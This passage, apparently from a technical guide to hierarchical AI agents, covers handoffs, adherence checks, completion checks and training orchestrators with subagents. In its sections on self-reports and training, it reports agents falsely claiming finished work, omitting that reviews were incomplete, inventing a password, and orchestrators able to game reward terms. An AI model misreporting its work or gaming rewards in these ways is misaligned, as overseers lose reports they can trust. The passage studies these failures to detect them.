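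Having the orchestrator check in at fixed intervals was less effective. Frequent checks helped on tasks with changing requirements but could lower overall success by interrupting work that was going well. In a cost comparison on GAIA2, requests for help accounted for only 9% of the system's spending, and the system cost 40% less in total than *AOrchestra*.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the program saves a subagent's transcript, including all its tool calls, so that its work is not lost when it stops. The upper layer can then reopen that exact context with more turns, or start a new subagent with new advice. Reopening avoids repeating work, but it also keeps any wrong assumption the subagent has made, so starting a new one will sometimes be better.

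A trained policy needs menu items for these choices, such as "continue", "start again" and "supply what the executor requested". The policy can't write the missing fact, so the program has to find it. The policy's state also has to show that the executor is stuck and why, or the policy can't learn when to use each item.

An upper layer can also learn from requests for help what to pass next time. In the crime-rate task, the agent eventually succeeded, so the final reward did not reflect the poor first handoff. Feng and colleagues' training method traced the request back to that handoff and wrote a correction telling the orchestrator to include the rates already collected. The method then trained the orchestrator towards the choices the orchestrator made when it could read the correction. A small orchestrator trained this way succeeded on 49.2% of GAIA2 tasks, compared with 46.1% when its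 reinforcement training used only final results.

### How much history to pass

The simplest remedy for lost state is to give the executor the complete history. This is the right choice for an eight-turn negotiation, because the text is short and any line might matter later. In long tasks, the amount of reading grows quickly because the model rereads earlier text at each step. If each of 100 steps adds 500 tokens, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens in one continuous conversation. If the task is split into ten subtasks of ten steps, with a 100-token report after each subtask, the total is about 280,000.

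*RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with a language model that gives subgoals to a subagent, a second copy of itself, which selects target points and poses for a robot arm. The subagent keeps its detailed history and returns a report. A single agent that did all the work in one conversation, with the same tools and instructions, used 4.9 times as many tokens and cost 2.4 times as much. The cost probably rose less than the token count because providers often charge less for text repeated from an earlier call.

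The single agent succeeded in 49 of 120 attempts, and the version with reports succeeded in 54. That difference is well within chance, but the short reports saved a lot of money without an obvious loss of success. In the web-search results, by contrast, the single agent was more accurate. The robot system also uses fuller reports, each with the outcome and the reason for it, a current image, the subagent's choices and corrections, and any unresolved problems. Stojanovska and colleagues' orchestrators received only the final answer.

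Instead of passing the full history, a system can select what each executor needs. *AOrchestra* compared passing no context, the full context and a selection on 50 research tasks, and the selection scored highest. An orchestrator can choose the facts afresh for each subtask, but it may omit the one that matters, as in the crime-rate task. With a fixed menu of actions, the developer can list the facts each action needs and have the program look them up.

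In an experiment on 40 long computer tasks, *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) shows that an agent needs more than a record of its finished work. When the agent could see its completed progress but not the goals, constraints and unresolved requirements, its average partial score fell from 55.9% to 44.0%. It fully completed seven tasks instead of nine, but that difference is too small to mean much. It made about the same number of calls, so it achieved less with a similar amount of work.

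*ACE* (2026) describes a compromise, a shared store that keeps every earlier step. Before each new step, a language model decides whether to show an old one in full, as a summary or not at all. These decisions are reversible because the store keeps the original, so a detail left out of a summary isn't lost. But the model chooses by reading summaries, so it may not restore an original whose summary omits the relevant detail.

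A shared store is also not enough if it lacks the information the executor needs. The coding subagents in *AppSci-Bench* had a workspace that persisted between calls, but the field name they needed was in the orchestrator's prompt, not in the workspace. For long tasks, the best default is to pass the goal and hard requirements word for word, add the other facts relevant to each action, and give the executor a way to look up the rest.

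### A handoff checklist

On the way down, the executor needs:

- the user's goal and the exact wording of any hard requirements;
- the instruction, with the facts it refers to, such as the amount of "the earlier offer";
- exact names, numbers and formats, copied by a program or supplied as a file;
- for anything blocked, the stop label, the prerequisite, who can grant it and what to do meanwhile;
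- results so far, including approaches that have failed;
- a clear distinction between facts from the user and guesses by the upper layer;
- a way to ask for missing information.

On the way back, the policy or orchestrator needs:

- a status that separates "finished", "failed", "blocked" and "still working", with a separate check because executors can report success falsely;
- the result and the evidence for it, such as the page where the executor found a figure;
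- the cause of any failure, with the exact error message or web address;
- partial results, and a saved context that the executor can resume;
- any new facts, commitments or unresolved requirements that affect the next choice.

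## Checking that the instruction was followed and finished

An executor can receive a clear instruction and every fact it needs and still do something else. It can also follow the instruction exactly without getting the intended result. A developer therefore has to check, for each abstract action, whether the executor followed the instruction and whether the work is finished.

Following an instruction and finishing it need separate checks. Suppose the policy picks "find out what the seller paid for the bicycle". If the executor asks and the seller changes the subject, the executor has followed the instruction but hasn't finished the task. The seller might also mention what they paid while the executor is praising the paintwork, which finishes the task before the executor has asked. Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction for a robot that washes a cup. The robot may complete every movement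 without getting the cup clean, so cleanliness has to be tested separately.

### Why an executor ignores a clear instruction

The instruction is only one of the executor's inputs. If the executor's role and the dialogue so far already point to a particular reply, the instruction may change little. In a long task, error messages and file contents accumulate after the instruction and can weaken its influence further.

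The executor also follows patterns learned in training. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models. The agent's standard plan for fixing a bug is to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. When the plan put the patch before the test, one model, Devstral-small, still wrote the test first. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, which makes repetition an easy remedy to apply to any action that runs for many steps.

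The executor may be right to depart from an instruction that conflicts with what it sees. If the seller has just accepted the buyer's offer and the policy picks "propose a counter price", a buyer that followed the instruction would reopen a settled deal. In the coding runs, GPT-5 mini often skipped the test on easy bugs, where the bug report probably contained enough to locate the fault. Its failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though that difference could be chance. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, the successful runs followed the plan more closely.

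The executor should therefore be able to decline an instruction and give a reason, rather than be expected to follow every one. When it declines, the log should record the action it took instead. Otherwise, if the executor is told to "propose a counter price" but accepts the offer, training will attribute the result to proposing a counter price.

### Waypoints that barely affected a robot's movements

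*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* measures how much other inputs can reduce an instruction's influence. In its robot system, the upper layer plans a series of waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and a number of steps. The lower layer turns each waypoint into movements, but it also receives the camera images and the original task instruction.

To test whether the lower layer used the target position, the researchers replaced it with the arm's current position and kept everything else the same, including the random noise from which the lower layer generates movements. Replacing the target changed the movements only 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did. Swapping the main camera image changed them 281% as much as new noise, and swapping the task instruction 158% as much. Replacing every target in 500 simulated tasks left the success rate at 91.0%.

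The training data is the likely cause. If each combination of scene and instruction appears with only one target, the lower layer can learn the right movement without using the waypoint.

The researchers made the target harder to ignore by feeding it into every layer of the lower model, but the success rate fell to 15%. The model did depend on the target, since erasing it changed the movements by 348% of the noise baseline. In the demonstrations, however, the distance to the target nearly equals the sum of the movements the model learns to predict. The model could therefore predict the movements from the target, and it made much less use of the camera.

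The repair that worked keeps the direct route but lets the target affect only the early, coarse stage of generating a movement. During training, the researchers also blurred the target with noise and hid it 15% of the time. Erasing the target then changed the movements by 42.6% of the baseline, and the model kept 82% of its earlier response to camera images. Success on the long tasks rose from 91.0% to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now lowered it by 7.4 points. On a real two-armed robot, successes rose from 46 to 51 out of 60 attempts, which could be chance.

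The researchers built the original system for this experiment and trained each version once, so the results don't show how common the fault is. A developer can't retrain a frozen language model in this way, but can still use the erasure test on it. The failed repair is also a reason not to choose the executor that reacts most strongly to instructions. For example, a buyer that names a counter-price regardless of what the seller says would score well on adherence but negotiate badly.

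### Plausible replies without follow-through

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained policy to direct a language model and tests the system on wildfire evacuations. An operator exchanges messages with a resident to persuade them to leave. On each turn, a policy trained by Q-learning on recorded conversations picks a persona, which comes with a persuasion strategy and example dialogues. The language model then writes the message.

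In one experiment, people played the residents. Zhang and colleagues pooled this system's conversations with those from two versions that had no trained policy, and compared them with an earlier study of human operators. Residents agreed to leave in 72% of the conversations with language models and 89% of those with human operators.

Unlike the later study, the earlier one had experimenters play the residents by choosing recorded lines. The mix of residents also differed. A babysitter who usually agreed to leave accounted for 45 of the 78 language-model conversations but only 12 of the 76 human ones. With the human study's mix of residents, the language models' rate would be about 65%, so the pooled figures probably understate the gap.

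Much of the gap came from conversations with a van driver who was stranded with elderly passengers and needed the operator to send a vehicle. Human operators persuaded him in 27 of 29 and language models in 9 of 18. The models often wrote plausible messages but made no concrete or coherent commitment. The system that used the trained policy persuaded him in only two of six. Across all residents, the language models succeeded 77% to 84% of the time when participants behaved as expected, but 47% to 60% when they made new demands or left the script.

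The models seem to have responded to the choice of persona. In a later simulation, the success rate was 92% when the policy chose the persona and 51% when the persona was fixed and didn't suit the resident. So an executor can adopt the requested manner and still leave out the action that matters. A check on "arrange transport" should look for a vehicle, a pickup point and a time, and preferably a dispatch record.

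### Measuring adherence

The most direct method is to apply the guessing test used to choose wordings to the agent's real conversations. A labeller names the action each output expresses, and the program compares that label with the instruction.

The results need a separate compliance figure for each action, because an average can be misleading. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) used scripts to check whether coding agents followed 2,053 instructions that developers had written for them. Mean compliance was 59.8%, but the instructions split sharply into those that agents always followed and those they never followed. A menu of actions with the same average might include several that the executor never carries out.

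For an action with several steps, the program can label each step. In the coding study, Liu and colleagues used a program to assign steps to phases, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with two people's labels on 320 steps. They then calculated three scores. Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear at all. Order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that the plan doesn't contain. The overall score is their geometric mean:

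adherence = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

A run that finds and patches the code but writes no tests covers two of the four phases. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so it scores 0.63.

Language models have particular trouble keeping to long plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote a plan and then acted freely. On three of four benchmarks, they carried out every checkable step in the declared order in 12% to 45% of runs. For one model on simulated household tasks, the share fell from 36.5% for plans of four or five steps to 9.5% for plans of six or seven. Some of that drop is expected, because longer plans have more steps to miss and a single missed step fails the whole plan.

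Oota and colleagues also wrote programs that force the agent to follow the plan's structure. Success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software tasks. The best program for household tasks tries several plans and keeps the most promising result, so better adherence may explain only part of that program's gain.

Matching labels also can't show that the instruction caused the behaviour. Suppose a buyer model makes a counter-offer 90% of the time when the instruction is "propose a counter price". That looks like good adherence, but the model might do nearly the same without being told. Swapping the instruction in the same saved states reveals this:

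influence = P(counter-offer | "propose a counter price") − P(counter-offer | "ask a question")

If the second probability is 85%, the instruction adds only five points. The developer should repeat identical runs, as in the wording test, and add a run with the instruction left blank.

Together, the two measures help identify the fault. A high match with little influence means the executor is mostly doing what it would do without the instruction. If the match is low but the influence is strong, the executor is responding to the instruction but not as the developer intended, so the instruction needs rewording.

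### What a language model misses as a judge

Labelling thousands of replies by hand is slow, so developers often use a language model as the judge. In *AURAL* (2026), a judge rated 91.3% of the replies in 300 dialogue examples as fully carrying out the plans they were paired with. As a control, the researchers paired the plans with random replies from other examples, and the figure fell to 6.0%, so the judge was not approving everything.

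Random replies are an easy test because they are usually about a different subject, yet the judge rated 31% of them as partly carrying out the plan. A harder control would use two replies to the same person under similar strategies, such as reflecting a feeling and restating events.

A judge measuring adherence should rate only how well each reply matches the assigned strategy. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) also prompts the judge to rate how likely the reply is to achieve the intended effect, so a reply that faithfully follows a poor strategy can lose marks.

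Judges can also score one system more harshly than another. Zhang and colleagues compared a language model's verdicts with human ones on whether simulated residents had agreed to leave. The verdicts matched in 72.2% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The model often marked conditional agreements as "maybe" where people counted them as successes. Its verdicts matched human ones 83% of the time for the system with the trained policy but 67% for each of the others, so some of the measured difference between systems could come from the judge. After Zhang and colleagues shortened and simplified the judge's instructions, the match rate rose to roughly 90%.

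*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent completed the task. When agents wrote no such messages, the best judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A judge should therefore see evidence of the result, such as a database record, as well as the conversation. No judge is needed for questions that code can settle, such as whether a counter-offer contains a price.

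### Deciding when a subgoal is complete

*LADDER* (2026) compares completion checks on 145 simulated robot tasks, each with one to ten pick-and-place subgoals. In the systems below, a VLA carries out the subgoals one at a time. It moves continuously and never signals that it has finished, so the system needs another way to determine when to start the next subgoal.

| Rule for moving on | Subgoals lost by moving on too early (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
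|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | 43.4 | 18.4 |
| The gripper opens after holding something | 32.6 | 21.7 |
| The gripper opens, then a model checks the image | 3.4 | 25.0 |
| The simulator's true state | 0.0 | 29.6 |

The time limit was the median time a subgoal took when the simulator determined whether it was finished, so about half of the successful attempts needed longer. The gripper rule adapts to how long each attempt takes, but an open gripper shows only that the attempt has ended, and the robot may have dropped the object on the way.

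The image check removed most of this error. After the gripper opened, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted the objects at the destination, excluding any still in the gripper. When it judged a subgoal complete, it was right 88.6% of the time. But it recognised only 61.8% of completed subgoals, and each miss kept the robot working on a subgoal it had already completed. In one of the three task groups, 4.4% of subgoals never started because of these misses.

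Although the check cut early departures by 29 points, the share of completed tasks rose by only about three. The robot often couldn't complete a subgoal at all, and a system that requires completion before moving on keeps retrying until time runs out. On the hardest group of tasks, the systems that used the image check or the simulator's true state never started 38.9% of their subgoals on average, because they were still retrying earlier ones.

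A completion check therefore needs a limit on retries. After a few failures, the program can put the subgoal at the end of the queue if the order doesn't matter, or return control to the policy with the status "failed".

Another system in the same benchmark, PSP-Agent, wrongly marked 16.2% of its subgoals as complete. It uses ready-made movements instead of a VLA, and each movement checks its own result, for example by testing whether the object has left its starting position. PSP-Agent still completed 40.1% of tasks, more than the VLA did even with perfect checks, so better checking can't make up for an executor that is unable to do the work.

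PSP-Agent's prompt contains a sensible rule for conflicting evidence. If an object went into a bin, where the camera can't see it, the model should trust the report that the robot put it there. If it went onto a plate, the model should trust the picture, because the object may have rolled off. A dialogue agent could similarly check the bank's record for a payment and the seller's words for a promise.

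### Self-reports and the cost of each mistake

Asking the executor whether it has finished takes less effort than an external check, but agents often wrongly report success. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent's final report either falsely claimed a full review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

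Handing off work can make false reports of completion more common. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although no more of the step had been done. An executor that passes work on may count it as finished.

Executors can also fail to report success. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a model that controlled a simulated body reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. It usually kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only four episodes.

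Telling the executor to check its own work has limited benefit. The coding agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) checked nearly every solution, but when a check correctly exposed an error, they repaired it only 49% of the time. Like the gripper signal, a self-report works best as a cue to run an outside check.

How strict that check should be depends on which mistake costs more. Let p be the probability that the work is finished, E the cost of moving on too early and L the cost of continuing after it is finished. Moving on is better when p · L is greater than (1 − p) · E, which means:

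p > E / (E + L)

Suppose a buyer loses 0.3 of the deal score by stopping its questions too early and 0.1 by asking an unnecessary one. The policy should regain control once the program estimates at least a 75% probability that the buyer has the answer. For an irreversible step such as a payment, the loss from stopping too early is much larger, so the threshold is close to 100%. A developer can set the threshold by hand or have the policy learn when to switch.

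The same reasoning applies to the choice of checker. On still images, *LADDER* found that Gemini 3.7 Flash recognised 59% of finished subgoals and 97% of unfinished ones, while GPT-6 Astra recognised 71% and 86%. If the subgoal is finished in only a fifth of checks, a "finished" verdict would be right about 81% of the time from Gemini and about 57% from GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-6 Astra as the checker, the system would waste less time on finished subgoals but move on too early far more often.

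### Failed work that nobody picks up

A correct report of failure helps only if the upper layer acts on it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code could give parts of a programming task to parallel subagents. It identified 804 coordination failures. In 42 of these, a subagent failed and the main agent did not retry, reassign or take over the work.

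In one case, Claude Code was translating a program into another language and told a subagent to look for inputs the new version would handle wrongly. A rate limit interrupted the subagent, and the main agent never restarted the search or did it itself. The finished program passed 147 of 148 tests, so its score gave little sign that the search was incomplete.

More often, subagents stopped before they had finished, as happened in 128 of the failures. Kimi Code, for example, had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for processing biological sequences. It divided 22 commands among 20 subagents and waited for all of them, assuming each could run for two hours. Two reported back before the deadline cut off the other 18, five of which had already written files. The main agent never checked or combined the work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

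Waiting can also hold up work that is already complete. In another run, Claude Code had built and checked a program that passed all 39 tests. Near the deadline, it started a ten-minute wait for a subagent it no longer needed, and time ran out before it could give its final response.

Ordinary code can prevent many of these failures. It can keep a list of open instructions, each with a deadline that leaves time to combine the results and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes. The program should treat silence as a failure and collect any partial files before it closes a subagent. A trained policy's menu for dealing with a stuck executor should also include "reassign" and "drop".

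## Training the policy with the executor in the loop

Every fault in the handoff affects the policy's training only by changing the reward. The policy adapts to that change without correcting the fault, so it can learn a lasting preference for other actions.

### A good action with a bad instruction

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions. Action A succeeds 90% of the time when the executor follows the instruction and 20% when it doesn't, and the executor follows it half the time. The executor always follows the instruction for action B, which succeeds 60% of the time. The policy learns these values:

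Q(A) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55

Q(B) = 0.60

The policy learns to choose B, which is the right choice because B succeeds more often with this executor. But the value table shows only that A is slightly worse than B. A developer who reads the table might delete A from the menu without realizing that A would succeed 90% of the time with an instruction that the executor always followed.

If the executor follows A in a share q of attempts, A is worth 0.2 + 0.7q, which passes 0.6 when q is about 57%. A small improvement in wording could therefore reverse the policy's preference, even if the executor still didn't always follow A.

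The fault also slows learning. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, telling a 90% success rate from a 60% one takes about 30 attempts at each action, while telling 55% from 60% takes about 1,500. The bargaining planner's training allowed only about 730 choices per action. Once the policy has learned to choose B, it seldom tries A, so repairing the fault later makes no difference unless the developer has the policy try A again.

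If the log records whether the executor followed each instruction, the developer can calculate A's success rate both when the policy chooses it (55%) and when the executor carries it out (90%). The policy has to learn from the 55%. If the program credited A only with the attempts in which the executor followed it, the policy would always pick A and succeed 55% of the time instead of 60%. The developer can use the 35-point gap to estimate how much a better instruction could raise A's success rate.

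That estimate may be too high if the executor follows A mainly in easy states. A buyer model, for example, might name a counter-price only when the seller already sounds flexible. Repeated runs from the same saved state reduce this problem.

Giving the policy a bonus whenever the executor follows its instruction would make things worse. A policy with a fixed menu can't reword an instruction that the executor often ignores, so it could earn more of the bonus only by picking instructions the executor already follows more often. A reward for following instructions belongs in the executor's training, if the developer trains the executor.

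### Freezing the executor

The developer can freeze the executor, train both layers, or use one model for both. Freezing the executor is simplest because its response to each instruction stays the same throughout training.

The best-documented commercial example is the orchestrator described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot. This is a language model that learns to create subagents, assign them subtasks and run them in parallel. The subagents are frozen snapshots from an intermediate stage of training, so only the orchestrator's weights change. The orchestrator receives their reports as observations, as it would a web page.

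Moonshot says it freezes the subagents because training both layers together is unstable and because the final result doesn't show which layer deserves the credit. The orchestrator may reach a correct answer by ignoring a subagent's mistake, or a wrong one after receiving nine good reports and one bad one.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the answer. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it can end up doing all the work itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. With that term alone, the orchestrator could collect reward by creating dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term, r_finish, rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The orchestrator could still collect r_finish by assigning trivial subtasks. That is a good reason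 to shrink λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, as the method does, so that only the answer counts by the end.

Moonshot also limits how long an attempt may take, measured in "critical steps". Each stage counts as the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the total work is 53 steps. Splitting the longest job into two equal halves would reduce the count to 16. Adding a subagent with a separate five-step job wouldn't change the count, so extra subagents don't help unless they shorten the longest job.

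The system scored 79.0% on searches that gather many separate facts, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished them up to 4.5 times faster. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of having subagents from the effect of training the orchestrator. Zhang also notes that outsiders can't reproduce the full details of the optimiser, data and component tests.

### Comparing decisions that share a past

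*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also freezes the executors, but it does more to identify which decision deserves the credit. The orchestrator, a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, first names a milestone, such as checking that an item matches the customer's order. It then writes a plan that lists the subtasks, the executor for each, and which subtasks need the results of others. After reading the results, it names the next milestone or gives its answer.

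Complete attempts at the same task differ in early decisions, late decisions and chance variation in the executors' work, so it is hard to judge any one decision from the final scores. Liu and colleagues' program therefore returns to a milestone or plan, keeps everything that came before it, has the orchestrator decide again, and reruns the rest of the task. The branches share a history, so they can be compared fairly.

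Each decision receives three rewards:

- *Performance* depends on how many of the later attempts succeed. The program calculates the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in the same number of attempts. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, two in four earn 0.92, and four in four earn 0.996. This keeps a single lucky run from counting as much as a longer record.

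- *Cost* compares later spending across branches with the same history, which discourages wasteful plans.

- *Completeness* is 1 if the milestone or plan is well formed and runs successfully, and 0 otherwise. It discourages plans in which two subtasks wait for each other or a step names an executor that doesn't exist.

The performance reward separates hopeless decisions from workable ones better than it separates good decisions from excellent ones, because four successes in eight attempts already earn 0.985.

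When Liu and colleagues replaced the branches with independent attempts, average scores fell by 3.5 points on maths, 4.2 points on household and shopping simulations, and 4.2 points on research questions. Removing the cost reward lowered scores by at most 1.7 points but raised token costs by 24% to 82%. The method rescales each reward separately before adding them, because different combinations can otherwise produce the same total. Adding the rewards before rescaling lowered scores by 1.3 to 2.0 points.

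None of these reward terms measures adherence directly. If a subagent ignores its subtask but finds the right answer, the orchestrator can still receive the full reward. However, an orchestrator that writes free text can learn which wordings work with its frozen executors.

Branching would also work for a bargaining agent with a simulated seller. The program could compare actions A and B from the same half-finished negotiation, even if the policy had stopped choosing A.

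### Training both layers

Training the executor can fix action A without changing its instruction. The training program compares each attempt at A with A's average score of 0.55. Attempts in which the executor follows the instruction score 0.35 above that on average, and the others score 0.35 below. The updates therefore make the executor more likely to follow the instruction, and once it does so more than 57% of the time, A becomes the better choice.

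But the policy's record of old attempts then becomes misleading. Suppose training raises adherence to A from 50% to 95%, so that A now succeeds 86.5% of the time. If nine in ten of the stored attempts at A came from the earlier executor, the policy's estimate is only 58%, and it keeps picking B. Discarding the old attempts removes this error, but the policy then needs new data every time the executor changes.

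Training can also stall if the policy stops choosing A early, because the executor then gets no practice at following A and never improves at it. The developer can prevent this by making the policy try every action some of the time throughout training.

In *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Yang, Long and Chang (2026) trained both layers of a system that calls software tools. The planner writes all the subtasks at once and specifies a tool and its arguments for each. The executor then makes the calls and can adjust the arguments after seeing earlier results. Both layers started as Qwen2.5-7B.

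The planner's reward counts how many of the correct argument values appear in the plan. It also measures how closely the executor's calls match a known correct sequence, so the planner learns which plans the executor can carry out. The executor has its own rewards for using the right format, obeying the tool's rules, and choosing the right tool and values. The table gives overall scores on BFCL-v3, the tool-calling test described earlier, and on API-Bank, which tests multi-step tool use.

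| System | BFCL-v3 | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no planner | 47.7 | 58.3 |
| Single trained model, no planner | 57.0 | 61.8 |
| Trained planner, frozen executor | 50.3 | 67.5 |
| Frozen planner, trained executor | 53.3 | 73.0 |
| Both layers trained together | 61.1 | 75.5 |
| Trained executor used without its planner | 59.2 | 73.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training only one layer isn't enough, which is true if the goal is to match their best scores. But the frozen-executor result is encouraging for developers who can't change the executor's weights. For them, the relevant baseline is the untrained model, and the trained planner scored 2.7 and 9.2 points above it. This assumes that the frozen executor was the untrained Qwen model, as the description suggests.

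The last row shows that the executor accounts for much of the gain from joint training. Adding the planner to the trained executor raised the scores by only about two points. On BFCL-v3's multi-turn tasks, the executor did slightly better without the planner.

In one example, a user asked to add migraines to a medical profile and supplied a username and password. A planner that was not trained with its executor wrote "Update the user's medical profile with the new symptom", and the executor invented the password "password123". The jointly trained planner named the tool and included the symptom, username and correct password. The improvement may not have required joint training, because the planner's reward explicitly counts correct values in the plan. A program that copied the user's details into the instruction would also have prevented the error.

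### Learning from shared successes

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) describes ORCHID, a system that controls a robot arm and avoids outdated value estimates by training on successful attempts instead. The planner reads a language instruction and generates a series of images showing how the scene should change, and the controller moves the arm to match each image in turn. Because the subgoals are images, the results show how two trained layers adapt to each other but not how wording affects them.

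Both layers first learn from demonstrations. The system then attempts each task several times and keeps the first success. It trains the planner on images from that run, which show states the controller actually reached, and trains the controller on the run's movements. It adds these runs to the earlier data, retrains both layers and repeats the process. An old success remains useful after the layers change because it still shows a way to do the task.

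On CALVIN, a simulated test with five instructions in a row, the average number completed rose from 2.69 to 4.28 after three rounds, and to 4.52 after a fourth, longer round. The share of sequences with all five completed rose from 29% to 71% and then to 78%. The method needs some successes to learn from, so it stalls when the first version almost always fails.

Part of this improvement came from the growing dataset. To separate this effect from the layers adapting to each other, Grislain and colleagues retrained each layer on successes from the first round, using the same amount of data as the original demonstrations. The table gives the average number of instructions completed for each pairing.

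| | Original controller | Retrained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 2.69 | 2.86 |
| Retrained planner | 2.45 | 2.89 |

Retraining only the planner made the system worse, even though its images were closer to states the controller could reach. Grislain and colleagues suggest that the images left out details such as how to approach or grasp an object. The original controller had learned to fill in those details from images of human demonstrations, which differed from the retrained planner's images.

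In both this study and the tool-use study, training only the lower layer worked better than training only the upper one. Both studies started with fairly weak lower layers, so a developer whose executor is a strong language model may gain less from training it.

### HiPER: one model in both roles

*HiPER* uses a single language model for both layers. On each turn, the model writes three things in order:

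1. **A decision to keep or switch.** The model reads the current state and its previous subgoal, then writes KEEP or SWITCH.
2. **The subgoal.** After KEEP, it copies the previous subgoal. After SWITCH, it writes a new one.
3. **The action.** It then takes one step in the environment, such as opening a cupboard.

For the task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet", the model might keep the subgoal of finding a cup for several turns, then switch to cleaning it.

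Ordinary reinforcement learning can give the same credit to everything the model writes on a turn. If the model chooses a sensible subgoal but then walks to the wrong room, the update treats both choices alike. HiPER instead calculates separate advantages for the subgoal and the action. An advantage measures how much better a choice is than the average choice in the same situation.

The calculation uses two learned estimates of future reward. V_high(s) is the expected reward when the model is about to choose a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, o) is the expected reward when it acts under subgoal o. In their simplest form, the three advantages are:

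- Action: r + γ · V(s′) − V_low(s, o)
- Subgoal: R + γᵏ · V_high(s′) − V_high(s)
- Keep or switch: (q − β) · [V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)]

In the action's advantage, r is the reward on that turn and s′ is the next state. V(s′) is V_low while the subgoal continues and V_high if the model is about to replace it. As in the options framework, the subgoal's advantage treats all k turns under that subgoal as one long step with total discounted reward R. In the third line, o is the previous subgoal, q is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it didn't, and β is the probability the model gave to switching.

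Suppose switching to a new subgoal has an expected reward of 0.7, keeping the old one has an expected reward of 0.5, and the model switches with probability 0.3. If it switches, the advantage is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so training makes switching more likely in that situation. If it keeps the old subgoal, the advantage is −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06, so training makes keeping it less likely.

With Qwen2.5-7B, HiPER succeeded in 97.4% of tasks on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 83.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The best earlier method, GiGPO, scored 90.8% and 75.2%. HiPER's lead was larger on household tasks that required the model to find and place two objects (95.5% against 79.2%).

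A test on a smaller model separates the effects of the output format and the credit assignment. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, succeeded in 68.2% of ALFWorld tasks with an ordinary prompt and 81.3% when the model also had to write the decision and subgoal. HiPER, which adds separate advantages to a similar training method, reached 95.3%. The format therefore added about 13 points and the credit assignment about 14. However, the format didn't help every method, and before training it lowered the success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%.

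### Subgoals that last only one turn

Separate advantages don't guarantee that a subgoal lasts long enough to be useful. In *HiPER*, subgoal switching became less frequent after an early period of exploration. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) retrained the released HiPER system on smaller models and found much less stable behaviour. By the end of training, Qwen3-0.6B was replacing a one-turn-old subgoal on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. It also kept some subgoals too long.

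A subgoal that changes every turn does little to coordinate actions. The keep-or-switch advantage compares expected rewards but doesn't account for how long the current subgoal has been active. In one of the three ALFWorld runs, the output format also broke down, and only 1.6% of outputs were valid by the end. The three runs had similar final scores, so that run apparently still completed most tasks. The effect was clearer on tasks with two objects, where success averaged 23% and varied widely between runs.

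Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues add two penalties to the keep-or-switch advantage:

new advantage = old advantage − 0.1 · c_short − 0.1 · c_stale

The penalty c_short applies when the model replaces a subgoal too early, and c_stale applies when it keeps one too long. Each lies between 0 and 1. The rough minimum length for a subgoal is two turns, and the rough maximum is eight. The penalties affect only the keep-or-switch decision and leave the task reward and the other advantages unchanged.

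With the penalties, premature switches fell to 7% of turns in ALFWorld, where the average subgoal lasted four turns, and to 15% in WebShop, where it lasted three. Success with Qwen3-0.6B rose from 83.3% to 91.4% in ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% in WebShop. With Llama-3.2-1B, success rose by 23.5 points in ALFWorld and 15.8 in WebShop, but from much lower starting scores. Each result comes from only three training runs, and the 95% interval for Qwen3-0.6B's 8.1-point gain in ALFWorld extends from 0.2 to 16 points. The tests don't show whether the larger models in the original study had the same problem.

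A developer can check for this by logging how many turns each subgoal lasts. If most last only one turn, the upper layer is adding text to every turn without giving the lower layer a stable goal.

### Whether instructions keep their ordinary meaning

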